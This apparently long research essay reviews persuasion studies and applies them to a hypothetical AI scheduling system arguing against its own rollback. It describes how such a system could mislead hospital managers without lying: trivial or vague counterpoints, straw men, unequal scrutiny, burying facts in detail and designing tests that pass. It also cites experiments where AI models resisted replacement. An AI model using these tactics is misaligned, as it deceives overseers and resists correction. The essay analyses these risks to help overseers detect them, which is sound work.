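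The effect is weaker on subjects that people already argue about. Michael Pfau and Michael Burgoon tested it during the 1986 Senate race in South Dakota, when voters had already seen many political advertisements. Inoculated voters resisted attack advertisements better than other voters did, even on issues that the inoculation message had not raised. The protection was strongest among people who identified strongly with a party, and it faded over three weeks. Inoculation protects a belief that someone already holds, so the memo can't inoculate managers who lean towards a rollback unless it first persuades them to favour the current version. The managers who approved the update are probably easier to inoculate.

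It is also unclear whether an arguer who can reply later gains much by answering an objection early. In a study of the 1988 presidential campaign, Pfau and his colleagues compared messages sent before an attack with rebuttals sent afterwards. The early messages were somewhat better at protecting opinions of the candidate's character, but not of the candidate's position. An AI system that can answer questions after the nurse has spoken may therefore have less need to inoculate the managers than one whose memo is its only chance to argue.

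John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis. Inoculation protected people better than supporting arguments or no message did, and it worked about as well against new attacks as against those the message had answered. The usual explanation predicts that messages that create a greater sense of threat will produce more resistance, but they did not reliably do so, so the evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

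Weiler, Matt and Hess (2021), in *Immunizing with information*, tested inoculation on 558 chatbot users. They randomly assigned the users to read different messages about how well the chatbot performed, before it failed to give a meaningful answer. Users who had read that it performed poorly were less inclined to abandon it because of the failure. That may be sensible if the warning was accurate, because they knew what to expect. But this tolerance is less desirable in overseers, who need to notice failures. If a scheduling system admits it is "not perfect", managers could see the next double booking as something they had already agreed to accept.

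### Stealing thunder

A lawyer whose client has a damaging secret must decide whether to reveal it or wait for the other side to do so. Revealing it first is known as stealing thunder. It differs from ordinary inoculation because the lawyer discloses the damaging fact itself and may offer no rebuttal.

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested the tactic on students acting as jurors. In the civil trial, 148 students heard a case about a shipyard worker who had been exposed to asbestos and died of lung cancer. An expert used medical records to testify that the asbestos had caused the cancer, but he had testified in an earlier trial that this method was not scientifically valid. One group of students never learned this, a second heard it from the opposing lawyer, and a third heard it from the expert himself. Whoever raised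 it, the expert gave the same rather weak explanation, that an expert could testify for both sides of such a controversial issue.

Stanchi reports that 43 percent of the students found for the worker's side when the opposing lawyer raised the earlier testimony, compared with 65 percent when the expert did. The fact and the explanation were identical, so the 22-point difference came from who raised the testimony first. When nobody mentioned it, the figure was 58 percent. With only about 50 students in each group, the 7-point gap between the expert raising the testimony and nobody mentioning it could easily be chance.

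In the criminal trial, which 257 students read or heard, a man accused of assault had previous convictions for the same crime. The defence did best when nobody mentioned the convictions, second best when it disclosed them itself, and worst when the prosecutor revealed them. The advantage of disclosing them may be somewhat inflated because, as Stanchi points out, only the students in the disclosure group heard the judge repeat the defence's argument that the convictions were irrelevant to guilt. The defence also made no reply when the prosecutor raised them, though few real lawyers would stay silent.

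The two trials suggest that an arguer should admit what is likely to come out and leave out the rest. Many lawyers apparently agree. In a 1972 survey of the District of Columbia bar, 93 percent said they would not disclose a legal authority against their client if the opposing lawyer had not cited it. The two double bookings are in the hospitals' records. A strategic system would have a reason to disclose them, even without a counterevidence rule, if it expected the nurses to speak up or the managers to check. If it expected neither, a rule that any opposing point can satisfy would give it no new reason to disclose them.

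In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003), mock jurors considered a driver charged over a fatal collision who had been drinking at a party beforehand. They saw the drinking as weaker evidence when the driver admitted it first than when the prosecutor brought it out. Some trial lawyers expect nearly the opposite. They think confessing first is a mistake because jurors assume that a lawyer is presenting the best possible case, so a damaging fact in it must be important. The researchers suggest that jurors are instead puzzled to hear a defendant offer evidence against himself, and resolve the puzzle by deciding that it can't be very damaging.

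The same research makes it doubtful that confession works mainly by building trust, although Williams and colleagues had found signs that it did. In one experiment, as Stanchi describes it, jurors found a driver guilty less often when he simply admitted drinking than when the prosecutor revealed it, but they did not find him more credible. When he added that he had felt able to drive, they found him more credible, but the drop in guilty findings was too small to rule out chance. The verdicts may be better explained by jurors reinterpreting the evidence, though the researchers could not tell whether jurors changed their view of the drinking before they reached a verdict or afterwards, to justify it.

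The tactic also seems fairly easy to defeat. When the prosecutor told the jurors that the driver had confessed first to manipulate them, the advantage disappeared. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports that an organisation's early disclosure of a crisis worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Careful attention may also defeat the tactic. In *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, Howard and colleagues (2006) made a trial hard for some jurors to follow by giving them a quieter, faster recording with more complex language and a distracting task. Confession reduced guilty verdicts among these jurors, but not among those who could concentrate. A manager reading the memo between meetings may respond more like the distracted jurors.

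However, warning people about the tactic has a drawback. A manager who learns to treat every voluntary admission as a trick will also penalise a system that disclosed the double bookings because the managers needed to know about them.

An arguer whose reputation is already poor may gain the most from admitting a counterpoint. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that a company that disclosed negative information about itself suffered less than one exposed by a third party, but only if people already thought badly of the company. The hospital's system has just put two operations in the same theatre, so its reputation may be poor too.

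An arguer can also gain trust by explaining why they are admitting a damaging fact or how they investigated it. In the main experiment of *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024), 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Their average rating of his trustworthiness, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 3.8 when an oversight committee revealed the donation and 4.8 when he revealed it himself. It rose to 5.6 if he also explained that he was coming forward to avoid breaking the public's trust, and to 5.7 if he instead described his team's extensive investigation. Neither addition gave the students substantial new facts about the donation.

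Across six experiments with 1,573 participants, explaining the reasons for a confession made the confessor seem more trustworthy by about as much as confessing first did (r = 0.13 in each case), but it did not make the confessor seem more expert. An AI system can easily add a sentence about wanting the managers to have the full picture. The sentence may be sincere, but it contains no information about the schedule, so the managers would be wise to give it little weight.

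### A flaw that costs little

Advertisers can often choose which of many flaws to admit, and there may be no one to point out the rest. In this respect, they are more like an AI system writing an unsolicited memo than a lawyer facing an opponent.

Stanchi describes advertisements for two fictional toothpastes and a beer. One for VIT toothpaste admitted that buyers might not like its colour but promised they would love its taste. One for Crick beer admitted that it had more calories and cost more than its rivals, but claimed it was more enjoyable to drink. Both did better than one-sided versions. But an advertisement for Shield toothpaste, which admitted only average whitening and praised its taste, did worse than its one-sided version. This may be because people care more about whether toothpaste whitens their teeth than about its colour, but the Shield advertisement also ran on television,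 while the others were in print.

Mike Allen classified the VIT advertisement as refutational, and O'Keefe did not. The seller never denies that the colour is unattractive, but suggests that it matters less than the taste. Someone enforcing a counterevidence rule would have the same difficulty deciding whether a system had conceded a point or dismissed it.

In a 1994 review of theories of two-sided persuasion, Ayn Crowley and Wayne Hoyer argued that admitting a trivial flaw does not make a seller seem more honest, while admitting too serious a flaw reduces the product's appeal by more than any gain in trust can offset. They recommended including a moderate amount of negative information, on moderately important points, and not putting it at the very start of the message.

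A seller can sometimes do better by admitting a flaw that implies a strength. Cornelia Pechmann studied this in 1992 using advertisements for ice cream. Many people believe that rich, creamy ice cream is fattening, so admitting that a brand is high in calories also suggests that it tastes good. Her two-sided advertisements were more effective when consumers connected the flaw with the strength. The beer's high price may have worked similarly by suggesting quality. Such an admission supports the seller's case even if it doesn't make the seller seem more honest.

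In the hospital, the equivalent might be admitting that the current version takes twenty minutes longer to produce a schedule because it compares more combinations of surgeons and theatres. The managers would learn of a real drawback, but most would probably conclude that the system was thorough. By this account, a strategic arguer who can choose freely would mention such a flaw rather than the fourteen clean months or the double bookings.

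Evidence from advertising supports the claim that admitting a flaw builds trust better than the claim that it increases sales. Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that two-sided advertisements made their source more credible, and that the results depended partly on which flaw the seller admitted and how it related to the product's strengths. Admitting a flaw without rebutting it does not seem to change an advertisement's persuasiveness on average, so the gain in trust may roughly cancel the harm done by the flaw. If so, whether the seller benefits depends on which flaw they admit.

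Advocates sometimes do better to concede more than a small flaw. Geoffrey Hazard, a law professor whom Stanchi quotes, advised advocates in a close case to concede as much as they can while still winning. A judge will agree more easily if agreeing means rejecting less of the other side's position. An AI system that followed this advice might accept a rollback in the two busiest theatres to stay in service in the other nine. Its overseers would gain something from this concession, whatever the system's motive.

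### What an honest arguer gains

The effects in these experiments are better supported than the explanations. People tend to trust a speaker who goes against an expected bias. A rebuttal gives some protection against later objections, and a damaging fact usually does less harm if the person it damages reveals it first. It is much less certain whether trust, threat or a changed reading of the evidence produces these results. The experiments also do not establish which of these processes, if any, accounts for the small average advantage of refutational messages.

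The predictions about a strategic AI system are conjecture. They assume that the system can guess what its overseers know and will soon hear, and that people respond to its admissions much as they do to a politician's or a witness's. The chatbot experiment makes the second assumption somewhat more plausible, but it measured whether people kept using a product after a failure, not whether they accepted its arguments.

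All these mechanisms also work for an honest arguer with a sound rebuttal. Suppose the hospital's system has carefully compared the two versions and found that the fourteen clean months are a poor guide to how the earlier version would cope with eleven theatres. It should tell the managers so, in much the same words that a strategic system would use. The managers would be right to trust it more for raising the point, and right to resist if someone later cites the fourteen months as proof that the earlier version is safer.

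Close reading should favour the honest system somewhat. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe cites many experiments in which strong arguments had a greater advantage over weak ones when people thought harder about the message. A manager who asks how the earlier version would perform with eleven theatres may find that a rebuttal has no substance.

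## How an arguer can obey a counterevidence rule and still mislead

People who favour a counterevidence rule seem to rely on a short argument:

1. The rule puts the opposing considerations before the audience.
2. An audience that has those considerations will weigh them properly.
3. So the audience's conclusion will follow the evidence.

The conclusion more or less follows if both premises are true. But a strategic arguer can make either premise false, without lying or breaking the rule, by selective disclosure, which means saying only true things but choosing which ones to say. In the hospital case, the system chooses which opposing point to include in its memo, how to word it, where to put it and how much detail to give.

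### Choosing the counterpoint

The rule requires an opposing consideration, while the argument for the rule needs the opposing considerations, or at least the ones that matter. A system can exploit this gap most simply by mentioning a true point that has almost no weight:

> Some staff found the earlier version's screens easier to read. But the current version has cut the average wait for surgery by 11 percent and should stay in service.

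A manager can test a piece of counterevidence by assuming it is completely right and asking whether the decision would change. Nobody would roll back a scheduling system because of its screens, so that point fails the test. The fourteen clean months pass, because a manager who fully accepted that evidence might well want the earlier version back.

An irrelevant counterpoint can be harder to spot than a weak one, because it may matter to some other decision. Suppose the memo's counterpoint is that the current version costs more to license. That would matter to the finance department, but the managers are deciding which version is safer for patients, and they would have to notice that the licensing cost has no bearing on safety.

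The system could also attack a straw man, a distorted version of an opposing argument that is easier to rebut than the real one. Suppose engineers have tried their correction in only one of the eleven theatres, and one of them proposes a rollback until they have tried it in the rest. The memo might say:

> Some staff would prefer that the hospitals never update the system. But the earlier version was itself an update, and without it they would still be scheduling on paper.

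The rebuttal is sound, and the engineer would agree with it. The memo could also be accurate, since somebody in a group of hospitals probably does dislike all updates. An arguer limited to true statements can look for the least sensible person on the other side and answer that person. The best check is to ask someone who favours the rollback whether the memo states their reason in words they would accept. The phrase "some staff" makes this harder because it doesn't identify anyone the managers could ask.

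A vague counterpoint protects the arguer later. The memo could mention "a few scheduling irregularities last month, which staff resolved". This covers the two double bookings that the nurses caught, so nobody could accuse the system of leaving them out. But a manager who reads it will probably imagine something milder, such as an operation listed at the wrong time. It helps to consider the worst event that the phrase could truthfully describe.

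### Presenting the counterpoint

Now suppose that the system leaves nothing out. Its memo includes the nurses' two double bookings and the limited trial of the correction:

> The current version has cut the average wait for surgery by 11 percent across eleven theatres, so hundreds of patients have had their operations sooner. The earlier version had no double bookings in fourteen months, but it scheduled only four theatres. Informal notes suggest that nurses adjusted two clashing bookings last month, although nobody has established the cause. Engineers have corrected the error behind last week's double booking, and a trial in one theatre went well. Rolling back would require two days of scheduling by hand. The current version should stay in service.

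Someone who wanted the rollback could write a memo from the same records:

> Nurses caught two double bookings last month and fixed them by hand. Last week the system made a third. Engineers have corrected the error behind that one, but they have tried the correction in only one of eleven theatres, and nobody knows whether the same error caused the other two. The earlier version scheduled only four theatres, but it had no double bookings in fourteen months. Waits have been 11 percent shorter since the update, but nobody has examined why. A rollback would take two days. The hospitals should go back to the earlier version.

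Both memos contain the same six considerations and satisfy even a rule that requires every important counterpoint. A manager who read only the first could easily form a different view from one who read only the second.

Much of the difference comes from unequal scrutiny, which means holding the evidence against a view to a higher standard than the evidence for it. The first memo points out that nobody has established the cause of the clashing bookings, but doesn't mention that the same is true of the shorter waits. The AI models in the self-preservation experiment did much the same with switching costs. A manager can detect unequal scrutiny by applying each doubt the memo raises about the other side's evidence to the memo's own evidence.

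Readers also scrutinise some messages more than others, even when the arguer does nothing to encourage it. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, cite a 2020 Gallup survey in which 69 percent of respondents were concerned that other people's news might be biased, but only 29 percent were concerned about bias in their own. A manager who approved the update may see the first memo as a plain statement of fact and the second as an attack.

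The order of the facts can matter even within a sentence. The first memo says that the earlier version had a clean record but scheduled only four theatres. The second says that it scheduled only four theatres but had a clean record. Each author ends on the fact they want the reader to remember. Swapping the two halves of any sentence built around "but" quickly shows how much of its effect depends on their order.

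The choice of units can create emphasis. If the theatres held 1,200 operations last month, the system could report the nurses' discoveries as two clashes in 1,200 operations, which makes clashes look rare. Someone else could report three double bookings in about five weeks, compared with none in the earlier version's fourteen months. Both reports would be correct. A manager would need to ask for the rate under each version, measured the same way, and ask whether anyone recorded the clashes that staff fixed by hand before the update.

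A difference in the kind of detail each side gets is a stronger sign of bias than a difference in space. In the Army's 1945 experiment, the two-sided talk gave the other side about four minutes out of 19, which would have been reasonable if the evidence for a long war was that much stronger. In the first memo, by contrast, the shorter waits come with a percentage, the number of theatres and a picture of patients who benefited, while the double bookings come with none of these. Adding evidence is one of the few message choices that persuade dependably, so an arguer can gain by adding detail to its own side and keeping the other side brief.

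A system can also hide a counterpoint in too much detail. It might attach the full log of manual changes, with the two double bookings somewhere in its hundreds of pages. For *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory experiment in which one player had to report private information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. These players chose complex reports more than half the time. This worked to their advantage because readers made systematic mistakes, perhaps because they did not suspect a motive for the complexity or overestimated their ability to interpret complex reports.

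Some of these tactics are visible in a single sentence. Menzner and Leidner examined 26,464 sentences and sorted the biases in them into 38 types, each with guidance on how to recognise it. Such a list might help a manager notice that "adjusted two clashing bookings" is a mild way to describe two double bookings. It is less useful for detecting unequal scrutiny. "Nobody has established the cause" is fair on its own, and a reader can see the unfairness only by comparing it with the sentence about waiting times.

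### An example with odds

A calculation shows how large the effect of one well-chosen concession could be. Suppose a manager starts with no opinion on whether keeping the current version is the better choice, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each fact then multiplies or divides those odds. A fact multiplies them by 3 if the manager would be three times as likely to see it when keeping the current version is the better choice as when it isn't. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

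The numbers here are invented. Three facts favour the system's view: the shorter waits multiply the odds by 3, the corrected error by 2, and the two days of manual scheduling by 2. Three facts count against it: the fourteen clean months divide the odds by 1.2, the limited trial of the correction divides them by 3, and the two double bookings that the nurses caught divide them by 5.

All the supporting facts multiply the odds by 12, and all the opposing facts divide them by 18. The final odds are 12/18, or about 0.67, which is a probability of 40 percent. A manager who knew all these facts would lean slightly towards the rollback.

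| What the manager reads | How the manager treats what may be missing | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts | Nothing is missing | 0.67 | 40% |
| One-sided memo | Trusts it | 12 | 92% |
| One-sided memo | Divides the odds by 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Memo that concedes the fourteen months | Trusts it | 10 | 91% |
| Memo that concedes the fourteen months | Divides the odds by 6 | 1.67 | 63% |

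A trusting manager who reads the one-sided memo ends up at 92 percent. A wary manager, who suspects that the system left something out, might divide the odds by 6 and end up at 67 percent. This manager still isn't wary enough, since the missing facts would justify dividing by 18, but the suspicion has removed nearly half of the error.

Then the system concedes the fourteen months, its least damaging counterpoint. The odds fall from 12 to 10. If the wary manager now decides that the system is being open and stops allowing for missing facts, the manager's belief in the system's view rises from 67 percent to 91 percent, even though the one new fact counts against that view. If the system also rebutted the fourteen months so well that they no longer counted, the manager's belief would reach 92 percent, the same as that of someone who had trusted the one-sided memo from the start.

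If the manager stays wary and still allows a factor of 6 for missing facts, the concession backfires. Dividing 10 by 6 gives odds of 1.67, or 63 percent, which is a little closer to the truth than before. But the manager has now seen one of those facts, worth a factor of 1.2, and might reasonably allow a factor of 5 for the rest. The odds would then be 2, the same as before the concession. So in this example the concession helps the system only if the manager's allowance falls below 5.

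This may help to explain the pattern in the meta-analyses. An unanswered counterpoint helps the arguer only when the drop in the audience's suspicion outweighs the damage to the arguer's case. A successful rebuttal removes that damage, so any drop in suspicion helps.

The example assumes that the facts are independent, so that learning one doesn't change how much another should count. The hospital facts aren't quite independent. If the error that engineers corrected also caused the clashes that the nurses caught, the correction deals with those clashes too, and they should count for less. The example also assumes that the manager gives each visible fact its proper weight, which presentation tactics are designed to prevent.

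The least realistic assumption is that one concession removes all suspicion, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Concessions do raise trust modestly in some experiments, but their average effect on persuasion is far smaller than a jump from 67 to 91 percent.

By the same arithmetic, even an honest concession can mislead. Suppose the system volunteers the strongest counterpoint, the nurses' two double bookings, and the manager responds by trusting the rest of the memo completely. The odds are then 12/5, a probability of 71 percent, which is slightly further from 40 percent than the estimate of the wary reader of the one-sided memo. Requiring the strongest counterpoint would work better than accepting the weakest, but readers would still need to ask what else was left out.

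### When a sceptical reader can force full disclosure

The wary manager's allowance of 6 was a guess. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions a reader can do much better by assuming the worst about anything an arguer leaves out.

Suppose the managers know that the system has counted last month's hidden double bookings and that it can either report the true count or report nothing. A system with a count of zero would report it, so the managers can infer from silence that there was at least one. A system with a count of one would then report it too, because otherwise the managers might think the count was five. Silence now implies at least two, and the same reasoning repeats until every system reports its count, except perhaps one with the worst possible count, which the managers can infer from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

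Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can withhold data and be as vague as he likes, but he can't say anything false. Because he could always reveal everything, whatever he says instead must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as full disclosure would. No product is therefore underrated. But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses his reports will be right on average, so if no product is underrated, none can be overrated either. The buyer therefore ends up knowing everything that matters to the purchase.

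If this result applied to the hospital, the managers wouldn't need a counterevidence rule. They could let the system argue only one side and assume that any information missing from the memo would weaken its case.

The result needs strong assumptions, however. One, which Milgrom points out, is that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts about the product. A buyer who can't tell whether anything is missing can't punish the salesman for leaving it out.

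Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only k of the N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown, but doesn't find out what they are.

If a counterevidence rule reserved one of the k places for an opposing point, the salesman would presumably choose the mildest one available. A buyer who expected this would conclude that every omitted opposing point was at least as damaging as the one included. A manager with a one-page memo from a system that has read thousands of records is in much the same position as the buyer. Managers who read the hospital memo this way would take the fourteen months as the mildest point against the system's view, and their confidence in that view should fall.

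### Readers who don't know what the arguer knows

Unravelling also fails when readers aren't sure that the arguer has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's later earnings. If investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and pass for a manager who has none.

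The hospital's managers may not know whether the system has searched the log of manual changes. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that the log contains a serious problem. The system will say so if it has searched and found nothing, but it won't mention the log if it has found a problem or hasn't searched.

- If the managers are certain that the system has searched, its silence means there is a problem.
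- If they think it equally likely that the system has or hasn't searched, silence raises the chance of a problem from 50 percent to 67.
- If they think there is only one chance in ten that it has searched, silence raises it to about 53 percent.

These managers reason perfectly and are right on average, but they still can't tell a system that is hiding a problem from one that never looked. The less they know about what the system has read, the more safely it can stay silent. Overseers may be especially unsure what an AI system has read if it searches many records before it writes, unless they keep a record of what it opened.

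Mentioning one counterpoint could make readers less likely to suspect that others were left out. In Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* (2006), a decision maker relies on an informed expert who may be biased. A reader in that position has to consider what an unbiased expert would have said. If unbiased experts usually mention points on both sides, a biased one has a reason to do the same, and a reader who sees one counterpoint may conclude that the expert looked for others and found none.

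Real readers are also more trusting than the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the simplest version of the disclosure game in the laboratory. A sender learned a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, whereas unravelling predicts that they will reveal nearly every number. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, and senders predicted their responses fairly accurately.

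This improved when the players got repeated feedback about what had been hidden. The hospital's managers may get very little such feedback. They will find out if the system causes another double booking, but they may never learn what was missing from a memo about a decision that turned out well.

A memo that admits one weakness might seem likely to make readers think about the others. Farina and Leccese tested a similar idea in *Hiding a Flaw?* (2025). In one version of their game, the sender had one secret number from 1 to 5. In another, the sender had two and could reveal both, one or neither. They expected receivers who saw only one of the two numbers to realise why the other was withheld.

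Senders expected this too. They revealed 33.4 percent of their 1s and 2s when they had two numbers, compared with 16.5 percent when they had one. But receivers did not become more sceptical, and in both versions their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, the average of all the numbers. If each number came up equally often, the published rates imply that nearly four in five of the hidden numbers in the one-number version were 1s or 2s.

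The result is partly encouraging for a counterevidence rule, since senders who merely expected suspicion revealed more bad news. But readers apparently don't take a visible gap next to a disclosure as a warning. The gap in a hospital memo would be harder to see, because nothing in the memo marks where the double bookings should be.

In these games the sender either reveals a number or hides it. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied senders who choose what to show from a larger pool of true evidence, which is closer to writing a memo. The results matched the theory's main predictions and suggested that selection is a bigger problem than concealment. Requiring an arguer to say more would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved if the arguer still picks what to add.

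### Choosing what to investigate

In the cases so far, the evidence already existed and the arguer chose how much of it to report. An arguer who controls which evidence is generated can mislead, or at least steer, an audience while reporting all of it.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and will convict if guilt is at least 50 percent likely. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of the investigation, but the prosecutor decides whom to question and which forensic tests to run.

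The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict only the 30 percent who are guilty if the investigation were perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the investigation points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is exactly 50 percent, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation as he did.

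The judge reasons correctly, and her beliefs average 30 percent across all the cases, as they should. The prosecutor gains because she has to make a yes-or-no decision. Lowering her belief from 30 percent to zero in some cases doesn't hurt him, since she was going to acquit those defendants anyway, and it lets him raise her belief in the other cases just enough for her to convict. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she is right about 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted them all without hearing any evidence.

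In the other 40 cases, the prosecutor reports a result that proves the defendant innocent. Anyone who judged him by how often he volunteered evidence against his own case would think he was scrupulous.

The hospital's system could do the same if the managers asked it to test the engineers' correction. It might rerun the schedules from a quiet month, when a working correction would certainly pass and a faulty one would often pass too. If the managers began 30 percent confident in the correction and needed to be 50 percent confident to keep the current version, the numbers could match the prosecutor's. The system would report every result, including the failures, but the managers would still keep the current version twice as often as they would after a perfect test.

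The argument for a counterevidence rule therefore also has to assume that someone gathered the evidence fairly. A reader can limit the damage by demanding more certainty. A judge who convicted only when she was at least 90 percent sure of guilt would convict at most 33 defendants in 100, however the prosecutor designed the investigation. A reader can also ask how often the investigation would have produced the same result for an innocent person. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model already knows this, but managers who see only that the correction "passed all tests" don't, and they may end up more confident than the judge was.

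### What the rule still achieves

The case for requiring arguers to deal with objections doesn't depend on their being honest. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe asked whether arguers have to choose between arguing well and winning. He compared four broad standards of good conduct with the results of persuasion experiments: an arguer should state the overall claim clearly, spell out the support for it, defend it against objections and pay close attention to the arguments.

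Messages that met the standards were generally more persuasive. Stating the conclusion was more persuasive than leaving it unsaid, with an average r of about 0.10 across 17 studies, and specific conclusions had a similar advantage over general ones. Naming the sources of evidence had an average advantage of 0.07, though most of the sources in those studies were good. The advantage was 0.14 for setting out the supporting argument in full and 0.08 for refuting objections.

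This matters for a counterevidence rule because people try to get around rules that put them at a disadvantage. If answering objections made arguments less persuasive, training an AI system to persuade would constantly push it to avoid answering them. But an honest system that answers the best objection to its view will probably be no less persuasive.

But an arguer with something to hide also gains from including a rebuttal, so readers can infer little from it about which kind of arguer wrote the memo. The average of 0.08 also doesn't isolate the effect of straw men. O'Keefe says he doesn't deny that some dubious tactics work, and he notes that a persuader with poor arguments has a reason to discourage close attention to them.

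Another benefit of the rule is that it gives readers something to check. O'Keefe discusses the worry that explicit arguments give listeners more claims to object to. For an overseer, this is an advantage. A memo that mentions the fourteen clean months gives a manager a reason to look at the earlier version's record, which the one-sided memo does not. A manager who asks how many double bookings each version has made may then open the log of manual changes and find the two that the nurses fixed.

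In the example with odds, a manager who had trusted the concession would go from 91 percent confidence to 67 percent after that discovery. If the manager then asked the engineers about the correction and learned that they had tried it in only one theatre, confidence would fall to 40 percent, the level the evidence supports. A strategic system would try to choose a counterpoint, such as the one about the screens, that didn't lead towards the log. But it can't always predict what a curious manager will ask next, and a specific claim about the other side gives the manager a better starting point for questions than no counterpoint at all.

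## What experiments with AI persuaders show about counterarguments

People wrote nearly all the messages in the experiments on sidedness. An AI system can write a longer argument in less time, answer each objection as the reader raises it, and do this with thousands of readers at once, so the averages from those experiments may not apply to it. Researchers have run many experiments with AI persuaders, but very few varied how the AI handled opposing arguments.

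### A health correction with three stated sources

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*. They showed 543 adults, recruited through a Chinese research platform, a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine because it could harm them or the fetus. Everyone then read a correction. The one-sided version gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe. The two-sided version was refutational, meaning it acknowledged common concerns about the vaccine's risks and then rebutted them. A label and logo attributed the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission or to an unspecified online source.

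The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the six combinations, then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed that the vaccine is safe for pregnant women.

| Stated source | One-sided correction | Refutational correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5.09 | 5.56 | +0.47 |
| National Health Commission | 5.66 | 5.81 | +0.15 |
| Unspecified | 5.26 | 5.59 | +0.33 |

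On average, people who read the refutational correction scored 0.31 points higher. Sidedness explained 1.6 percent of the variation in belief, which corresponds to an r of about 0.13. This correlation is a little above the average of 0.08 from the older experiments and well within the range expected from a new study.

The stated source mattered about as much as whether the correction was refutational. Belief was 0.41 points higher when the correction was attributed to the health authority than when it was attributed to DeepSeek, and corrections attributed to DeepSeek did no better than those with an unspecified source. A one-sided correction from the health authority did about as well as a refutational one from DeepSeek.

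The advantage of rebutting looks largest for DeepSeek, but with about 90 people in each combination, chance could easily produce such differences between sources. The experiment could reliably detect a difference between two sources' advantages only if it was at least about 0.7 points, more than twice the average advantage. It therefore can't show whether answering objections helps an AI system more than it helps a health authority.

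Xu and colleagues also estimated indirect effects, or how much of the effect of sidedness passed through an intermediate step. They estimated a total effect of 0.32 points in this analysis, of which 0.28 passed through people's ratings of how persuasive the message was. This is less informative than it sounds because someone who has just come to believe a message will probably also call it convincing, so ratings of belief and persuasiveness may measure nearly the same thing.

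The credibility results are also odd because the health authority's indirect effect through credibility, compared with the unspecified source, was 0.76 points, more than twice its total effect of 0.31. DeepSeek had an indirect effect of 0.21 but no significant total effect, though the researchers advise caution about the DeepSeek figure. Neither analysis tested the discounting hypothesis's prediction that the refutational correction would make its source more credible.

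The experiment also differs from the hospital case. Its message was only labelled as coming from an AI, and the message was true. Nobody measured what participants believed beforehand, and every group read a correction, so the results show which correction did better but not whether either one changed anyone's mind. Participants had also just read the claim that the vaccine was dangerous, so the refutational correction answered a worry that the experiment itself had raised. An AI system writing to hospital managers might have to raise the worry before answering it.

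Xu and colleagues recommend that health chatbots use the refutational structure, partly to make their corrections "appear balanced, transparent, and persuasive". The advice is reasonable when the chatbot is right about the vaccine. The experiment didn't test a false message, but nothing in its results suggests that the same structure would fail to persuade people when the chatbot is wrong.

### Film recommendations that mention a drawback

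A smaller experiment tested the nonrefutational form. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) asked 129 people to rate explanations of why a streaming service had recommended a film. ChatGPT drafted the explanations and the researchers edited them. The one-sided explanations gave three attractive features, such as the visuals and the score. The two-sided ones gave two attractive features and ended with a mild drawback, such as graphic violence, without playing it down.

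People preferred the one-sided explanations on all four measures. Their average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.38 for the one-sided explanations and 3.02 for the two-sided ones. Trust was 3.31 for the one-sided explanations and 2.99 for the two-sided ones. In older advertising research, by contrast, admitting a flaw tended to raise credibility.

The design somewhat favoured the one-sided form. Each two-sided explanation gave one fewer reason to watch the film, and the drawback always came last, where several participants said it left a strong impression. The researchers also caution that people's familiarity with the films may have affected the ratings. People have little to lose from a bad film recommendation, so the result may not apply to managers deciding about patient safety, who may well want to hear about drawbacks.

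Given this result, a developer who trained a recommendation system to produce the explanations users rated highest would probably teach it to leave out the drawbacks. Users even gave the one-sided explanations higher scores for transparency, 3.80 against 3.48, because they were asked only whether they understood why the system had recommended the film.

### Acknowledging the other person's view

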